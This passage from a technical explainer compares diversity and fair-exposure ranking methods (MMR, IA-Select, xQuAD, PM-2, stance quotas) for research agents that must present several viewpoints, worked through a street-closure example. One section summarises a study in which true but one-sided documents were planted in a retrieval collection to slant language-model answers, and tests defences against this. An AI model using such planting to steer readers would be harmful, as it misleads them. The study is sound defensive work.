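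With the new index, the forum results came from a narrower range of sellers. The share of seller revenue bands with at least one retrieved document fell from 78.3% to 68.1%, and coverage of sellers with different lengths of experience fell from 81.2% to 75.6%. This is partly because the ordinary index returned more off-topic documents, which came from a wider range of sellers. Among documents that mentioned the topic of the question, the new index covered more revenue bands than the ordinary one. However, only 35.4% of the documents it retrieved mentioned the topic, up from 24.8% with the ordinary index. An agent that balances its sources by opinion should therefore also check whether they come from a range of people.

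In all these tests, the "population" is the collection itself. Agrawal and colleagues say that they treat the documents as a sample of people's opinions and that this fails if the collection is biased. If the traders' association had added enough of its own pages to the collection, a selection with the same excess of B documents would have a distance of zero. The method suits a council searching the responses to its own consultation, where the collection at least matches the people who took part. A web agent can't relabel a search engine's index, but it could add similar labels to the pages it has downloaded. It would still need a poll or another outside source to know what distribution to aim for.

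## Choosing a varied set from the documents found

Better searches can bring all four viewpoints into the pool, but the agent still has 20 documents about the street and time to read only five. A retriever scores each document separately, which is why four of its top five argue for A. Selection algorithms avoid this by choosing documents one at a time and rescoring the rest after each choice. The simplest compare documents with one another and need no list of viewpoints. Others compare each document with such a list, which suits contested questions better, but they differ in how many of the five places they give a large group.

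### Penalising repetition

Goldstein and Carbonell, in *Summarization*, describe a reporter who searches a news archive for air disasters. The top result and more than 30 results after it are about the crash of TWA Flight 800. All are relevant, but the reporter may well give up before reaching a different crash.

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a remedy called maximal marginal relevance (MMR). The system takes the most relevant document first. It then gives each remaining document $d$ the score

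$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(d,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{j\in S}\text{sim}(d,j)$$

where $q$ is the query and $S$ is the set of documents already chosen. The first term rewards relevance, and the second subtracts the document's similarity to whichever chosen document it most resembles. The system takes the highest scorer, adds it to $S$ and repeats. With $\lambda=1$ this is the ordinary ranking, and with $\lambda=0$ only difference counts. Goldstein and Carbonell suggest starting at about 0.3 to see the range of material, then raising $\lambda$ to about 0.7 with a narrower query.

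Suppose the first document chosen for the street is an article about exhaust fumes. The table gives made-up similarities for four other documents, along with their MMR scores with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Document | Viewpoint | Similarity to the query | Similarity to the first choice | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another article on exhaust fumes | A | 0.88 | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| Article on road accidents outside the school | A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
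| Traders' reply disputing the fume readings | B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Letter about parking for disabled people | D | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

MMR correctly rejects the second article on fumes but picks another A document instead. The traders' reply scores badly because it discusses the same readings as the article it disputes. The article on accidents is both closer to the query and less like the first choice than the letter about parking is, so no value of $\lambda$ would rank the letter higher.

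### Different wording, same viewpoint

The similarity score doesn't reliably show whether two documents share a viewpoint. As with search queries, documents can express the same viewpoint in different words or opposite viewpoints in similar words. Embeddings don't solve this, because they mostly represent a document's subject.

Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested how well embedding models follow an instruction to find arguments on one side of a claim. With the best of the three models, a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. If a claim had as many supporting arguments as opposing ones, a model that ignored the instruction would be wrong about half the time. Deleting the stance word, such as "supporting", changed the query's similarity to wrong-side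 arguments by only 0.036 on average.

Adding a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and the document together, barely helped, and the wrong-side share was still 38.5%. Sparacino and colleagues reduced that share to 2% by training the embedding model on pairs of opposing arguments. But the trained model was worse at matching the topic. On a separate test set, the share of results that took the requested stance on a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. A research agent can avoid this trade-off by asking a language model what each of its 20 documents argues.

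MMR has had mixed results on contested questions, about as one would expect from this. Chen and Choi applied it to the top 100 passages for each BERDS question, after tuning $\lambda$ on separate data. It raised the share of questions with every viewpoint in the top five in four of eight combinations of retriever and collection. The largest gain was three percentage points, from 30.6% to 33.6%. In all eight, fewer of the selected passages contained any listed viewpoint. Chen and Choi suggest that the gains were small because passages can differ in meaning without differing in perspective.

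MMR is still useful for handling near-duplicates. If ten news sites carry the same press release from the traders' association, it will keep one and push the other nine down.

### Covering the list

The alternative is to compare documents with the list of viewpoints. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, developed an algorithm called IA-Select for ambiguous searches such as "Flash", which could mean a piece of software, a comic-book hero or an English village. IA-Select tries to maximise the chance that an average user finds at least one useful result. For a contested question, the equivalent is the chance that a randomly chosen person finds at least one document that makes their case:

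$$F(S)=\sum_v p_v\Big(1-\prod_{d\in S}(1-m_{d,v})\Big)$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of people who hold viewpoint $v$, and the match probability $m_{d,v}$ is the estimated chance that document $d$ argues for $v$ well enough to satisfy someone who holds it. The product is the chance that none of the chosen documents satisfies that person, so one minus the product is the chance that at least one does.

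Finding the best possible set is NP-hard in general, so IA-Select builds the set greedily:

1. Give each viewpoint a remaining weight $U_v$, which starts at $p_v$.
2. Score each document by $\sum_v U_v\,m_{d,v}$ and take the highest scorer.
3. Multiply each $U_v$ by $1-m_{d,v}$ for the document just taken.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the places are full.

A document adds less to the score when the set already contains more documents, so the theorem behind HERO's choice of queries applies here too. It guarantees that the greedy set scores at least about 63% of the best possible score. When each document carries only one viewpoint, the greedy set is the best possible, because adding a document for one viewpoint doesn't change how much a document for another would add.

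IA-Select can miss the highest-scoring set when documents carry several viewpoints. Suppose two viewpoints have equal support. One general article has a match probability of 0.8 for each, and each viewpoint also has a specialist article with a match probability of 1. IA-Select picks the general article first, since it scores 0.8 against 0.5 for a specialist, then adds one of the specialists for a total of 0.9. The two specialists together would have scored 1.

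The 63% guarantee applies to the score, and a set can score well while missing small groups. With a match probability of 0.8 for every document in the street's pool, the retriever's top five (4 A and 1 B) score 0.743, and the best possible five score 0.883. The retriever's five therefore reach 84% of the maximum, well above the guaranteed 63%, even though they include nothing for C or D.

Maximising the score also doesn't always cover every viewpoint on the list. If the available documents for the largest viewpoint are weak, a third or fourth one may add more to the score than the first document for a small viewpoint. The IA-Select paper acknowledges this, and *Efficient Diversification of Web Search Results* (Capannini, Perego and colleagues, 2011) gives it as a reason for an alternative method that allocates results in proportion to each meaning's popularity. That method also ran about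 a hundred times faster, though the speed matters little for an agent with 20 documents.

Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2010), in *Exploiting Query Reformulations for Web Search Result Diversification*, proposed xQuAD, which adds the document's relevance to the original query:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{rel}(d)+\lambda\sum_v p_v\,m_{d,v}\prod_{j\in S}(1-m_{j,v})$$

With $\lambda=1$ and the same inputs, xQuAD makes the same choices as IA-Select. With smaller values, relevance can easily outweigh the sum in the formula. Suppose that A, B, C and another A already fill four of the street's places, and that a third A document has a relevance of 0.9 and the D document 0.6. The sum is then 0.064 for D and 0.017 for A, a difference of less than 0.05, while the relevance scores differ by 0.3. xQuAD therefore picks the D document over the A document only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.86. An agent that has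 already discarded irrelevant documents could set $\lambda$ to 1.

Santos and colleagues take their sub-queries from three large search engines' related and suggested searches, then use a retrieval model to score each document against every sub-query. An agent already has a query for each viewpoint, but Sparacino and colleagues' results suggest that scoring documents against those queries would be risky. For example, a document that denies any harm to trade would score highly on a query about harm to trade. The perspective detector described earlier is a safer source for $m_{d,v}$.

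### Handing out places like seats in parliament

IA-Select's designers argue against giving each meaning of a search term its proportional share of the results. If 60% of the people who search for "Flash" want the software, a proportional page of ten would have six results about it, even though the official site alone may satisfy most of those users. Dang and Croft (2012), in *Diversity by Proportionality*, argue for proportional shares because they treat a list of results as a sample that should represent the larger set of documents. If 90% of the documents found for "java" are about the programming language and 10% are about the island, their ideal list of ten has nine about the language and one about the island.

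Their algorithm, PM-2, borrows the Sainte-Laguë method, which New Zealand uses to allocate seats in parliament. Places are seats, viewpoints are parties, and each viewpoint's share is its vote. Before filling each place, PM-2 calculates a quotient for every viewpoint,

$$\frac{p_v}{2s_v+1}$$

where $s_v$ is the number of places that $v$ already holds. The viewpoint with the highest quotient gets the place and fills it with its best document. A viewpoint's quotient falls to a third of its original value after one place, a fifth after two and a seventh after three. Dang and Croft take the shares from the documents found, but an agent can use a poll instead, for the reasons given earlier.

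The table shows the results of both algorithms for the street example. The calculations use the poll shares as weights, assume each document carries one viewpoint, and set xQuAD's match probability to 0.8 and its $\lambda$ to 1. Each cell lists the numbers for A, B, C and D, in percentage points.

| Place | PM-2 quotients | PM-2 picks | xQuAD scores | xQuAD picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52, 28, 12, 8 | A | 41.6, 22.4, 9.6, 6.4 | A |
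| 2 | 17.3, 28, 12, 8 | B | 8.3, 22.4, 9.6, 6.4 | B |
| 3 | 17.3, 9.3, 12, 8 | A | 8.3, 4.5, 9.6, 6.4 | C |
| 4 | 10.4, 9.3, 12, 8 | C | 8.3, 4.5, 1.9, 6.4 | A |
| 5 | 10.4, 9.3, 4, 8 | A | 1.7, 4.5, 1.9, 6.4 | D |

After choosing one A document, PM-2 divides A's weight of 52 by 3. The result, 17.3, is still more than C's 12, so A also takes third place. In xQuAD, the same document leaves only a fifth of A's weight unsatisfied, so A's score drops from 41.6 to 8.3, below C's 9.6. PM-2 ends with the proportional set of 3 A, 1 B and 1 C, and would not add a D document until seventh place. xQuAD ends with 2 A, 1 B, 1 C and 1 D, which covers every viewpoint.

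A developer who picks one of these algorithms is therefore choosing between proportionality and coverage, perhaps without noticing. The difference grows with the number of places. If every viewpoint had plenty of documents and the agent could read 20, PM-2 would divide the places 10, 6, 2 and 2, which is close to the poll results. xQuAD would divide them 6, 5, 5 and 4, which is closer to an equal split.

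### How settings and data change the result

xQuAD covers the whole list only because the match probability in the example is high. At 0.6 or 0.7, it would choose 2 A, 2 B and 1 C. At 0.5, it would choose 3 A and 2 B, which covers fewer viewpoints than PM-2 does. A low probability means that one document may not be enough to satisfy the people who hold a viewpoint, so xQuAD adds more documents for the largest groups as insurance. D gets one of the five places only if the probability is above about 0.71.

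The match probability also differs between documents, and it is likely to be lowest for viewpoints the detector rarely encounters. If the detector gave the D document 0.5 and all the others 0.8, D's score for the last place would fall from 6.4 to 4.0, and a second B document would take the place with 4.5. The agent could prevent this by opening the D document before the selection and raising its match probability if the document does argue for disabled access. This would add one page of reading.

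Both algorithms can also take account of a document that carries more than one viewpoint. In PM-2, a document gets credit for the viewpoint whose turn it is and for the others it contains:

$$\lambda\,t_{v^*}m_{d,v^*}+(1-\lambda)\sum_{v\neq v^*}t_v\,m_{d,v}$$

where $t_v$ is the quotient of viewpoint $v$ and $v^*$ is the viewpoint with the highest quotient. The viewpoints in the chosen document then share the place in proportion to their match probabilities. The D document about the street also supports delivery hours. If it has a match probability of 0.8 for both C and D, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, PM-2 picks A, B, D, A, A. This is the set of 3 A, 1 B and 1 D that gave everyone in the poll a source they could approve. With the same information, xQuAD picks A, B, D, A, B. Once the agent recognises that one document speaks for two groups, neither algorithm leaves anyone out, and the remaining disagreement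 is only over whether A or B gets the fifth place.

Dang and Croft compared the algorithms on 98 queries from an annual search evaluation, reordering the top 50 results for each query from a collection of about 50 million web pages. On their measure of proportionality, which runs from 0 to 1, PM-2 scored 0.477, xQuAD 0.453, MMR 0.402 and the original ranking 0.401. PM-2 and xQuAD covered about the same share of subtopics in their top 20 results: 46% and 47% for the 2009 queries, and 65% and 64% for the 2010 queries. But these subtopics were different things a searcher might want, not sides of a dispute, and Dang and Croft weighted them equally because they had no data on popularity. With equal weights, there are no small groups for PM-2 to leave out, so the near-tie in coverage doesn't apply to a case like the street.

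They also found a weakness that does apply to research agents, which is that PM-2 gives a viewpoint its place even if the pool has no document for it. If the search had found no C document, the fourth place would still go to C, and PM-2 would fill it with whatever scored highest for C, perhaps an article that mentions delivery vans in passing. For queries where the original search had found fewer than half the subtopics, PM-2 worsened the results more often than it improved them, and xQuAD had a better ratio of gains to losses. An agent should set a minimum match probability and, when no document reaches it, search again for that viewpoint before giving its place to another.

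### Two for, two against and one neutral

A stance quota is a much simpler rule, since it needs only a label for each document and a fixed number of places for each label. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested one as a defence against manipulation in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. They studied what happens when someone manipulates a collection by adding true documents that all argue for the same side. Fact-checking can't catch this because the added documents contain nothing false.

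Yang and colleagues wrote 210 questions on 42 disputed topics, five for each, and built two versions of a document collection, one with extra documents in favour of each proposal and the other with extra documents against. A language model wrote the extra documents from real arguments on ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. Two people checked 252 of the 588 extra documents and judged that the sources supported every claim and that every document was clearly one-sided. The largest addition was seven documents per topic, which made up 18.9% of the ProCon documents on an average topic but well under 1% of the whole collection, which also held about 52,000 general documents.

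For each question, the system retrieved documents and gave five of them to a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote an answer of three to five sentences. A different model labelled the answer as supporting the proposal (+1), neutral (0) or opposing it (−1). The stance score is the average of these labels, so a score of +0.373 means the share of supporting answers was 37.3 percentage points higher than the share of opposing ones.

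To fill the quota, a small classifier labels the top 20 documents as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the system takes the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and the highest-ranked neutral one. If a label has too few documents, the system looks further down the ranking, as far as rank 50. It then fills any empty places by rank, regardless of label. Yang and colleagues also tested telling the model that the documents might be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

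| How the system chose the five documents | Score with extra documents in favour | Score with extra documents against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five, with the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Random five from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| MMR | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Two for, two against, one neutral | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Two for, two against, one neutral, with the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

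The instruction did little on its own, especially when the extra documents opposed the proposal. A model can weigh both sides only if it has evidence from both. The quota removed most of the slant by itself, and adding the instruction brought both scores close to zero.

MMR did better than the instruction but worse than the quota, clearly so when the extra documents were against the proposal. When they were in favour, the difference between MMR and the quota was small enough to be due to chance. In the "against" collection, MMR let through fewer planted documents than the quota, an average of 0.90 per question compared with 0.99, yet its answers were more slanted. So counting planted documents is a poor way to judge a defence. Genuine documents can also all lean the same way, and MMR doesn't prevent that. The comparison slightly favours the quota, which could search down to rank 50 while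 MMR had only the top 20.

Adding just two documents per topic, or 6.4% of the ProCon documents, still had an effect, with scores of +0.115 and −0.129 without any defence. The quota and the instruction together reduced these effects too, but by amounts that might be due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeated the test at the highest level of added documents with models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot. When the extra documents were in favour, the defence lowered the four models' scores from between +0.318 and +0.495 to between +0.045 and +0.063. Labelling 20 documents on a graphics processor took about 1.5% of the time the model needed to write an answer.

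The quota and the instruction also helped when nobody had tampered with the collection. GPT-5.4 rated how well each answer covered the relevant arguments from 1 to 5, without being told which system wrote it. The average rose from 3.995 to 4.505, while ratings for accuracy and for support from the sources barely changed. Two people who rated about 50 pairs of answers also gave higher coverage ratings, by 0.35 and 0.43 points, roughly half the gain in GPT-5.4's ratings of the same pairs. Yang and colleagues did not test the quota without the instruction here, so the gain may be partly due to the instruction.

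### What a neutral average can hide

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a stance score near zero does not establish balance. If 105 answers argued only for the proposal and 105 only against, the average would be zero, but each answer would present only one side. In their own results without tampering, the average also did not reflect an improvement in coverage. It was +0.043 with the top five documents and +0.033 with the full defence, practically the same, although the ratings for coverage rose by half a point.

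A better test would report how many answers took each side and how many of the main viewpoints each answer included. The second figure is needed because a vague answer that mentions no arguments would also count as neutral. Zero may not be the right target either. In the poll about the street, 72% support the closure in some form and 28% oppose it, so a set of answers that matched public opinion would score +0.44, and a system that moved the score to zero would misrepresent that opinion. On factual questions, aiming for zero risks false balance, which a later section discusses.

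The quota has a further problem in the street example because A, C and D are all on the same side. The system takes the two highest-ranked supporting documents, which will probably both be A, and two of B. The fifth place depends on the classifier. If it labels "close it, but with exceptions" as neutral, the fifth document is C or D. If it labels C and D as supporting, the pool has no neutral document, and the place goes to the highest-ranked remaining document, probably another A. If each document carries one viewpoint, the quota therefore leaves out at least one of C and D, and may leave out both. It also gives B 40% of the places, although B has 28% of the people.

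Yang and colleagues saw versions of both difficulties. In 10 of 420 cases, the search found no neutral document in the top 50 results. One of these cases was a question about selling birth control over the counter, where the set chosen by quota had three supporting documents and two opposing ones. Mislabelled documents were more common. At least one of the five chosen documents had the wrong label in 30.5% of the questions with extra documents in favour and 23.3% of those with extra documents against.

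The worst example was a question about electronic voting machines. Two documents defended the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier labelled them as opposed because of their angry tone. The system chose five documents that the classifier had labelled as two for the machines, two against and one neutral, but four were for and one was neutral. Four of the five were planted, up from three without the quota. A disability charity could easily cause the same error by writing that closing the street without parking bays would be a disaster. Its position is D, which supports the closure, but a classifier that responds to tone would file it under B.

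### Combining the methods

For the street, a quota on viewpoints avoids most of these difficulties. The agent gives one place to each listed viewpoint for which it has opened a document and confirmed that the document argues for that viewpoint. It then assigns the remaining places by the Sainte-Laguë quotient. With one place each, the quotients are 17.3 for A, 9.3 for B, 4 for C and 2.7 for D, so the fifth place goes to A. The result, 2 A, 1 B, 1 C and 1 D, is the same as xQuAD's, but the quota doesn't require anyone to guess a match probability. If the user asked only what most residents think, the agent could skip the guaranteed places and use the quotient from the start.

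MMR is useful at this point for choosing between documents with the same viewpoint. A's case rests on air quality and safety, so if the first A document is about exhaust fumes, MMR would choose the article on road accidents as the second. The same choice was a fault in the earlier example, but here the agent needs a different argument for the same view, because B, C and D already have their places in the set.

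If the agent can read only three documents, it can't choose a separate document for each of the four viewpoints. Choosing by size would select A, B and C and drop disabled access again. The agent should first look for documents that support more than one viewpoint. Here, the D document also supports delivery hours, so three documents can cover all four viewpoints.

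## Sharing attention fairly among viewpoints

After choosing five documents, the agent has to list them in some order, and people pay most attention to the top of a list. Even with the same five documents, a viewpoint can get more or less attention depending on where its documents appear. Research on fair ranking offers several ways to measure and share this attention, mostly designed for ranking job applicants, landlords and authors. These methods need some changes to work for viewpoints, and further changes when the reader is a language model.

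### What a place in the list is worth

A document's exposure is the attention it can expect to receive because of its position. Search researchers often give position $j$ the weight

$$w_j=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

so first place counts as 1, second as 0.63, third as 0.5, fourth as 0.43 and fifth as 0.39. Other researchers assume that attention falls faster. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, use weights that halve from one place to the next, which they say closely follow earlier observations of how people read rankings. The table applies both sets of weights to the proportional selection for the street, which has three A documents, one B and one C.

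| Order | Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, C, A | Logarithmic | 64.0% | 21.4% | 14.6% |
| A, A, A, B, C | Logarithmic | 72.3% | 14.6% | 13.1% |
| A, B, A, C, A | Halving | 67.7% | 25.8% | 6.5% |
| A, A, A, B, C | Halving | 90.3% | 6.5% | 3.2% |

Moving B from second place to fourth reduces its exposure by about a third with the logarithmic weights and by three-quarters with the halving weights. An exposure figure therefore means little without the weights used to calculate it. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that attention also depends on appearance, with results that stand out visually getting more attention than their position predicts.

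By ordering documents well, an agent can include every viewpoint and still keep each one's exposure close to its poll share. In a covering set with two A documents and one each for B, C and D, A has 40% of the documents and the others have 20% each. In the order A, B, A, C, D, the logarithmic weights give A 50.9% of the exposure, B 21.4%, C 14.6% and D 13.1%, compared with poll shares of 52%, 28%, 12% and 8%.

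### Equal exposure and earned exposure

The selection methods in the previous section are meant to serve the reader, while fair-ranking methods are also meant to be fair to the people whose work or opinions appear in the list. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine a website that ranks six applicants for a software job by the share of employers who would find each one relevant. The three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so the men take the top three places. The groups differ by only 0.03 in average relevance, but the average man gets 0.71 units of exposure and the average woman 0.39. Singh and Joachims say the women get 30% less exposure, but the paper's position weights give a figure of about 45%.

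To correct this, they replace the fixed order with a set of probabilities. If $P_{d,j}$ is the probability that document (or applicant) $d$ appears in position $j$, then

$$\text{Exposure}(d)=\sum_j P_{d,j}\,w_j$$

The simplest rule is that the average exposure must be the same in every group. Another makes exposure proportional to merit. For groups $G$ and $H$, this means

$$\frac{\text{Exposure}(G)}{U(G)}=\frac{\text{Exposure}(H)}{U(H)}$$

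where $\text{Exposure}(G)$ is the group's average exposure and $U(G)$ its average relevance. A further version applies the same ratio to expected clicks, which Singh and Joachims model as exposure multiplied by relevance.

All these rules are linear in the probabilities, so a standard solver can find the most useful set of probabilities that satisfies them. The system then uses a theorem by Birkhoff and von Neumann to turn the probabilities into a mixture of ordinary rankings, and draws one for each user.

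In a version of the job example with slightly higher scores, equal exposure lowered the ranking's usefulness to employers by only 0.4%. But equal exposure doesn't depend on relevance. If the women's scores had been 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the system would have produced the same ranking, and roughly every second place would have gone to someone almost no employer wanted. Making exposure proportional to merit avoids this, if people can agree on what merit is.

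### Fairness over many rankings

No single list can treat equally relevant documents equally, because only one of them can come first. Biega and colleagues get around this by adding up attention over a series of rankings. If item $i$ receives attention $a_i^l$ and has relevance $r_i^l$ in ranking $l$, they require the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_l a_i^l}{\sum_l r_i^l}$$

to be the same for every item. Attention and relevance both use scales that sum to 1 in each ranking, so the total unfairness is

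$$\sum_i\Big|\sum_l a_i^l-\sum_l r_i^l\Big|$$

Before each new ranking, the algorithm finds the items that have so far received less attention than their relevance warrants and moves them up. A minimum quality score stops it from moving irrelevant items to the top.

They tested this on Airbnb listings, using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. With a fixed ranking, unfairness grew steadily with every search. In the version where readers look only at the first result, the algorithm brought unfairness back close to zero about once every 1,728 searches for Geneva, which is the number of listings there. The street's 20 documents would need only about 20 reports, but perhaps only a few people will ever ask about it.

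Adding up attention across topics can also hide neglect on one of them. A disability charity could receive plenty of attention in reports about train stations and none in reports about the street. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by measuring exposure separately for each information need. Its principle is that equally relevant documents should receive equal exposure on average over repeated searches for the same thing. A fixed ranking of equally relevant documents always breaks this principle, while shuffling them at random for each search satisfies it.

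If readers continue from each position to the next with probability $\gamma$, each of $m$ equally relevant documents should receive

$$\epsilon^*=\frac{1-\gamma^m}{m(1-\gamma)}$$

For five documents and $\gamma=0.5$, the target is 0.3875 each. Diaz and colleagues measure a system's distance from the target as

$$\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon^*\rVert^2=\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2-2\,\epsilon\cdot\epsilon^*+\lVert\epsilon^*\rVert^2$$

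where $\epsilon$ lists the exposure each document actually receives. The first term on the right measures how unevenly the system spreads exposure, and the second measures how much of it goes to relevant documents. A fixed order of five relevant documents has an unevenness of 1.33 and an error of 0.58. Shuffling them reduces the unevenness to 0.75 and the error to zero. Shuffling the whole web would also spread exposure evenly, but almost all of it would go to irrelevant pages.

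*Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) describes a public evaluation that used this approach. Each system returned several rankings for the same query, and the organisers scored the average exposure of groups of authors. They modelled readers as having a chance of stopping after each document that depends on the document. On a contested question, many readers may stop at the first article that agrees with them, so the exposure of the articles below it would depend on the reader's views.

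### When the group is a viewpoint

The groups in these studies are usually easy to define. For viewpoints, the agent has to decide what to equalise, because Singh and Joachims average exposure over the documents in a group. In the street's pool, equal average exposure would give the 12 A documents 60% of the total and the single D document 5%, which match their shares of the pool. The traders' association could therefore raise B's exposure by posting more pages. Biega and colleagues note that adding up attention by web domain similarly favours large organisations, and they say whether this is fair is a policy question.

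An agent with a poll can instead set each viewpoint's total exposure:

$$\sum_{d\in v}\text{Exposure}(d)=p_v\sum_j w_j$$

Here $p_v$ is the viewpoint's share in the poll. This rule is also linear, so the same solver can handle it, and the traders' extra pages no longer help B.

The agent also can't be sure which documents belong to which viewpoint. It can allow for this by weighting each position by the detector's match probability, $m_{j,v}$:

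$$E_v=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,m_{j,v}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Labeling errors near the top distort measured exposure the most. If the detector labels the first of five documents with full confidence as arguing for D, but it actually argues for A, D will appear to have 33.9% of the exposure while having none. The same mistake in fifth place would give D an apparent 13.1%. If the agent has time to check only a few labels, it should start at the top.

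Measurements can also leave out small groups. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses only male and female labels, partly because calculating a reliable rate for each topic requires enough queries in each group. As its authors acknowledge, this excludes non-binary and transgender people from every figure. An evaluator who measured exposure only for viewpoints with several documents would likewise leave out D.

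A document can also support more than one viewpoint. The D document supports delivery hours as well as disabled access, so in the order A, B, A, D, A it could give both C and D 14.6% of the exposure, bringing the total to 114.6%. Splitting the credit keeps the total at 100% but gives C and D only 7.3% each, although anyone who reads the document learns both reasons. Full credit makes more sense for checking whether readers will encounter a viewpoint, while split credit is better for comparing exposure with a poll in which each person holds one view.

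Merit is even harder. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of such methods, describes the value judgement behind merit-based exposure as giving documents what they "deserve" based on their relevance. In the job example, relevance is the share of employers interested in an applicant. The closest equivalent in the street example is the share of readers interested in a document, but that would reward a viewpoint for being popular. Using a retriever's score as the measure of relevance would instead reward a viewpoint for resembling the question.

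Biega and colleagues recommend equal attention when people suspect a ranking is biased but can't confidently correct it. They also suggest it for lists that don't answer a query, such as the candidates on an election information site. Equal attention seems a sensible default for documents that make different value judgements with similar care, since a relevance score can't settle whether clean air matters more than access to a pharmacy. On factual questions, the quality of the evidence is a better reason to give documents unequal attention.

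### Fair on average, but not for each reader

Random rankings let a system meet a target that no single list could, but each person still sees only one list. Suppose the agent wants D's exposure to match its 8% share in the poll exactly. Fifth place gets 13.1% of the exposure, so D can appear there in only 61% of reports, and the other 39% of readers would not see it. If D took first place whenever it appeared, it could be in only 24% of reports.

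This is less of a problem for an Airbnb landlord, whose income adds up over many searches. A reader doesn't benefit from viewpoints that appear only in other people's reports. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) calculates exposure separately for each user-item pair, which can reveal that a system treats some users differently, but each figure is still an average over the rankings that the user might have received.

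Asking again may not help either. For ease of use, Singh and Joachims suggest tying the random draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a query sees the same ranking. If a person's first report on the street left out D, the next report would then leave it out too.

An agent can avoid most of this by fixing which viewpoints appear and randomising the rest. Every report would include A, B, C and D, but the agent could vary their order and choose the two A documents at random from the 12 available. Each A document would then appear in one report in six on average, instead of the same two appearing every time. The drawback is that two people who ask the same question get different reports, so the agent should record its random choices for anyone who wants to check them.

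### How people respond to one-sided results

Experiments have found that people's attitudes can shift towards the views in highly ranked search results, a shift known as the search engine manipulation effect. Cau and Tintarev (2024) review this research in *Navigating the Thin Line* and note that most of it involved people with mild opinions. In one study they cite, the effect was smaller when people saw a warning that the results were biased.

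Their own experiment had 257 participants with strong opinions on atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms. Each participant searched a set of 40 results on one of these topics, and the ranking leaned either slightly or heavily against the participant's opinion. Half the participants also saw labels marking each result as for, against or neutral.

People with the heavily slanted rankings clicked on a narrower range of stances. On a diversity index that is zero when all clicks go to one stance, they averaged 0.28, while people with the more balanced rankings averaged 0.47. Most of the clicks in the heavily slanted group went to results that opposed the person's own opinion. So a ranking can get people to read opposing views, but here they read less of other views.

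Of the 257 participants, 49 left without clicking on a result, and 65% of those 49 had seen the heavily slanted rankings. Cau and Tintarev suggest that the opposing results may have put them off, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this. An agent that puts only opposing articles at the top to challenge a reader may therefore lead that reader to leave without opening any.

The effect of the labels was less certain. Average diversity across all participants was 0.43 with labels and 0.32 without, a difference that didn't meet the study's strict threshold for significance. It did meet the threshold among people who clicked on at least one result, but Cau and Tintarev added that analysis after seeing the data. All the labels in the study were also correct, and an agent might mislabel some results. Participants saw lists of links, and people reading an agent's report may pay attention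 differently, perhaps relying mostly on the opening summary.

### When the reader is a language model

A model reads the documents that a research agent retrieves, and a person then reads what the model writes. *Towards Fair RAG* (Kim and Diaz, 2025; preprint 2024) assumes that the model pays equal attention to every document it receives and none to the rest. Under that assumption, the street's proportional set would give A 60% of the exposure and B and C 20% each, regardless of the order of the documents.

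Kim and Diaz tested random rankings with twelve systems, combining three retrievers with four language models, on seven tasks that involved personalising an answer. A document counted as useful if giving it to the model on its own improved the answer. For each question, the system drew 100 rankings and gave the model the top five documents from each. It filled each place by picking a remaining document with probability

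$$P(d)=\frac{\exp(s_d^{\alpha})}{\sum_{d'}\exp(s_{d'}^{\alpha})}$$

where $s_d$ is the document's retrieval score, rescaled to lie between 1 and 2. A high $\alpha$ gives almost the same ranking every time, and a low one spreads the places more evenly.

They published detailed results for two of the tasks, each tested on twelve systems. When rankings were slightly random, answers were on average at least as good as with a fixed ranking for all twelve systems on a writing task with news articles, and for eight of them on a classification task with academic papers. Only three of these 24 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement. When rankings were nearly random, quality fell in all 24 comparisons, and the drop was statistically significant in 21. With fairer retrieval, answers also tended to draw more evenly on different sources, though the models used fewer of the documents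 they received.

The results suggest that some variety in sources needn't make answers worse. But Kim and Diaz tested fairness between individual documents, not between opinions or demographic groups, and their tasks had many useful documents to choose from (31% of all documents in the news task). A street with one D document leaves less room for random choice.

Randomness also can't correct a bias in the scores it starts from. Tikoo (2026) tested this with gender in *Towards FairRAG*, using Wikipedia biographies of 2,400 women and 2,400 men. GPT-4o mini received five biographies at a time and had to name role models or leading figures in a field, citing the biographies. Tikoo ran 80 trials with each of four ranking methods. "Forced" ranking aims for equal numbers of women and men, while "representative random" ranking tracks exposure as it fills the list and adjusts the odds towards an equal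 split.

| Ranking | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of citations | Answers correctly cited from the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Random, weighted by relevance | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Representative random | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

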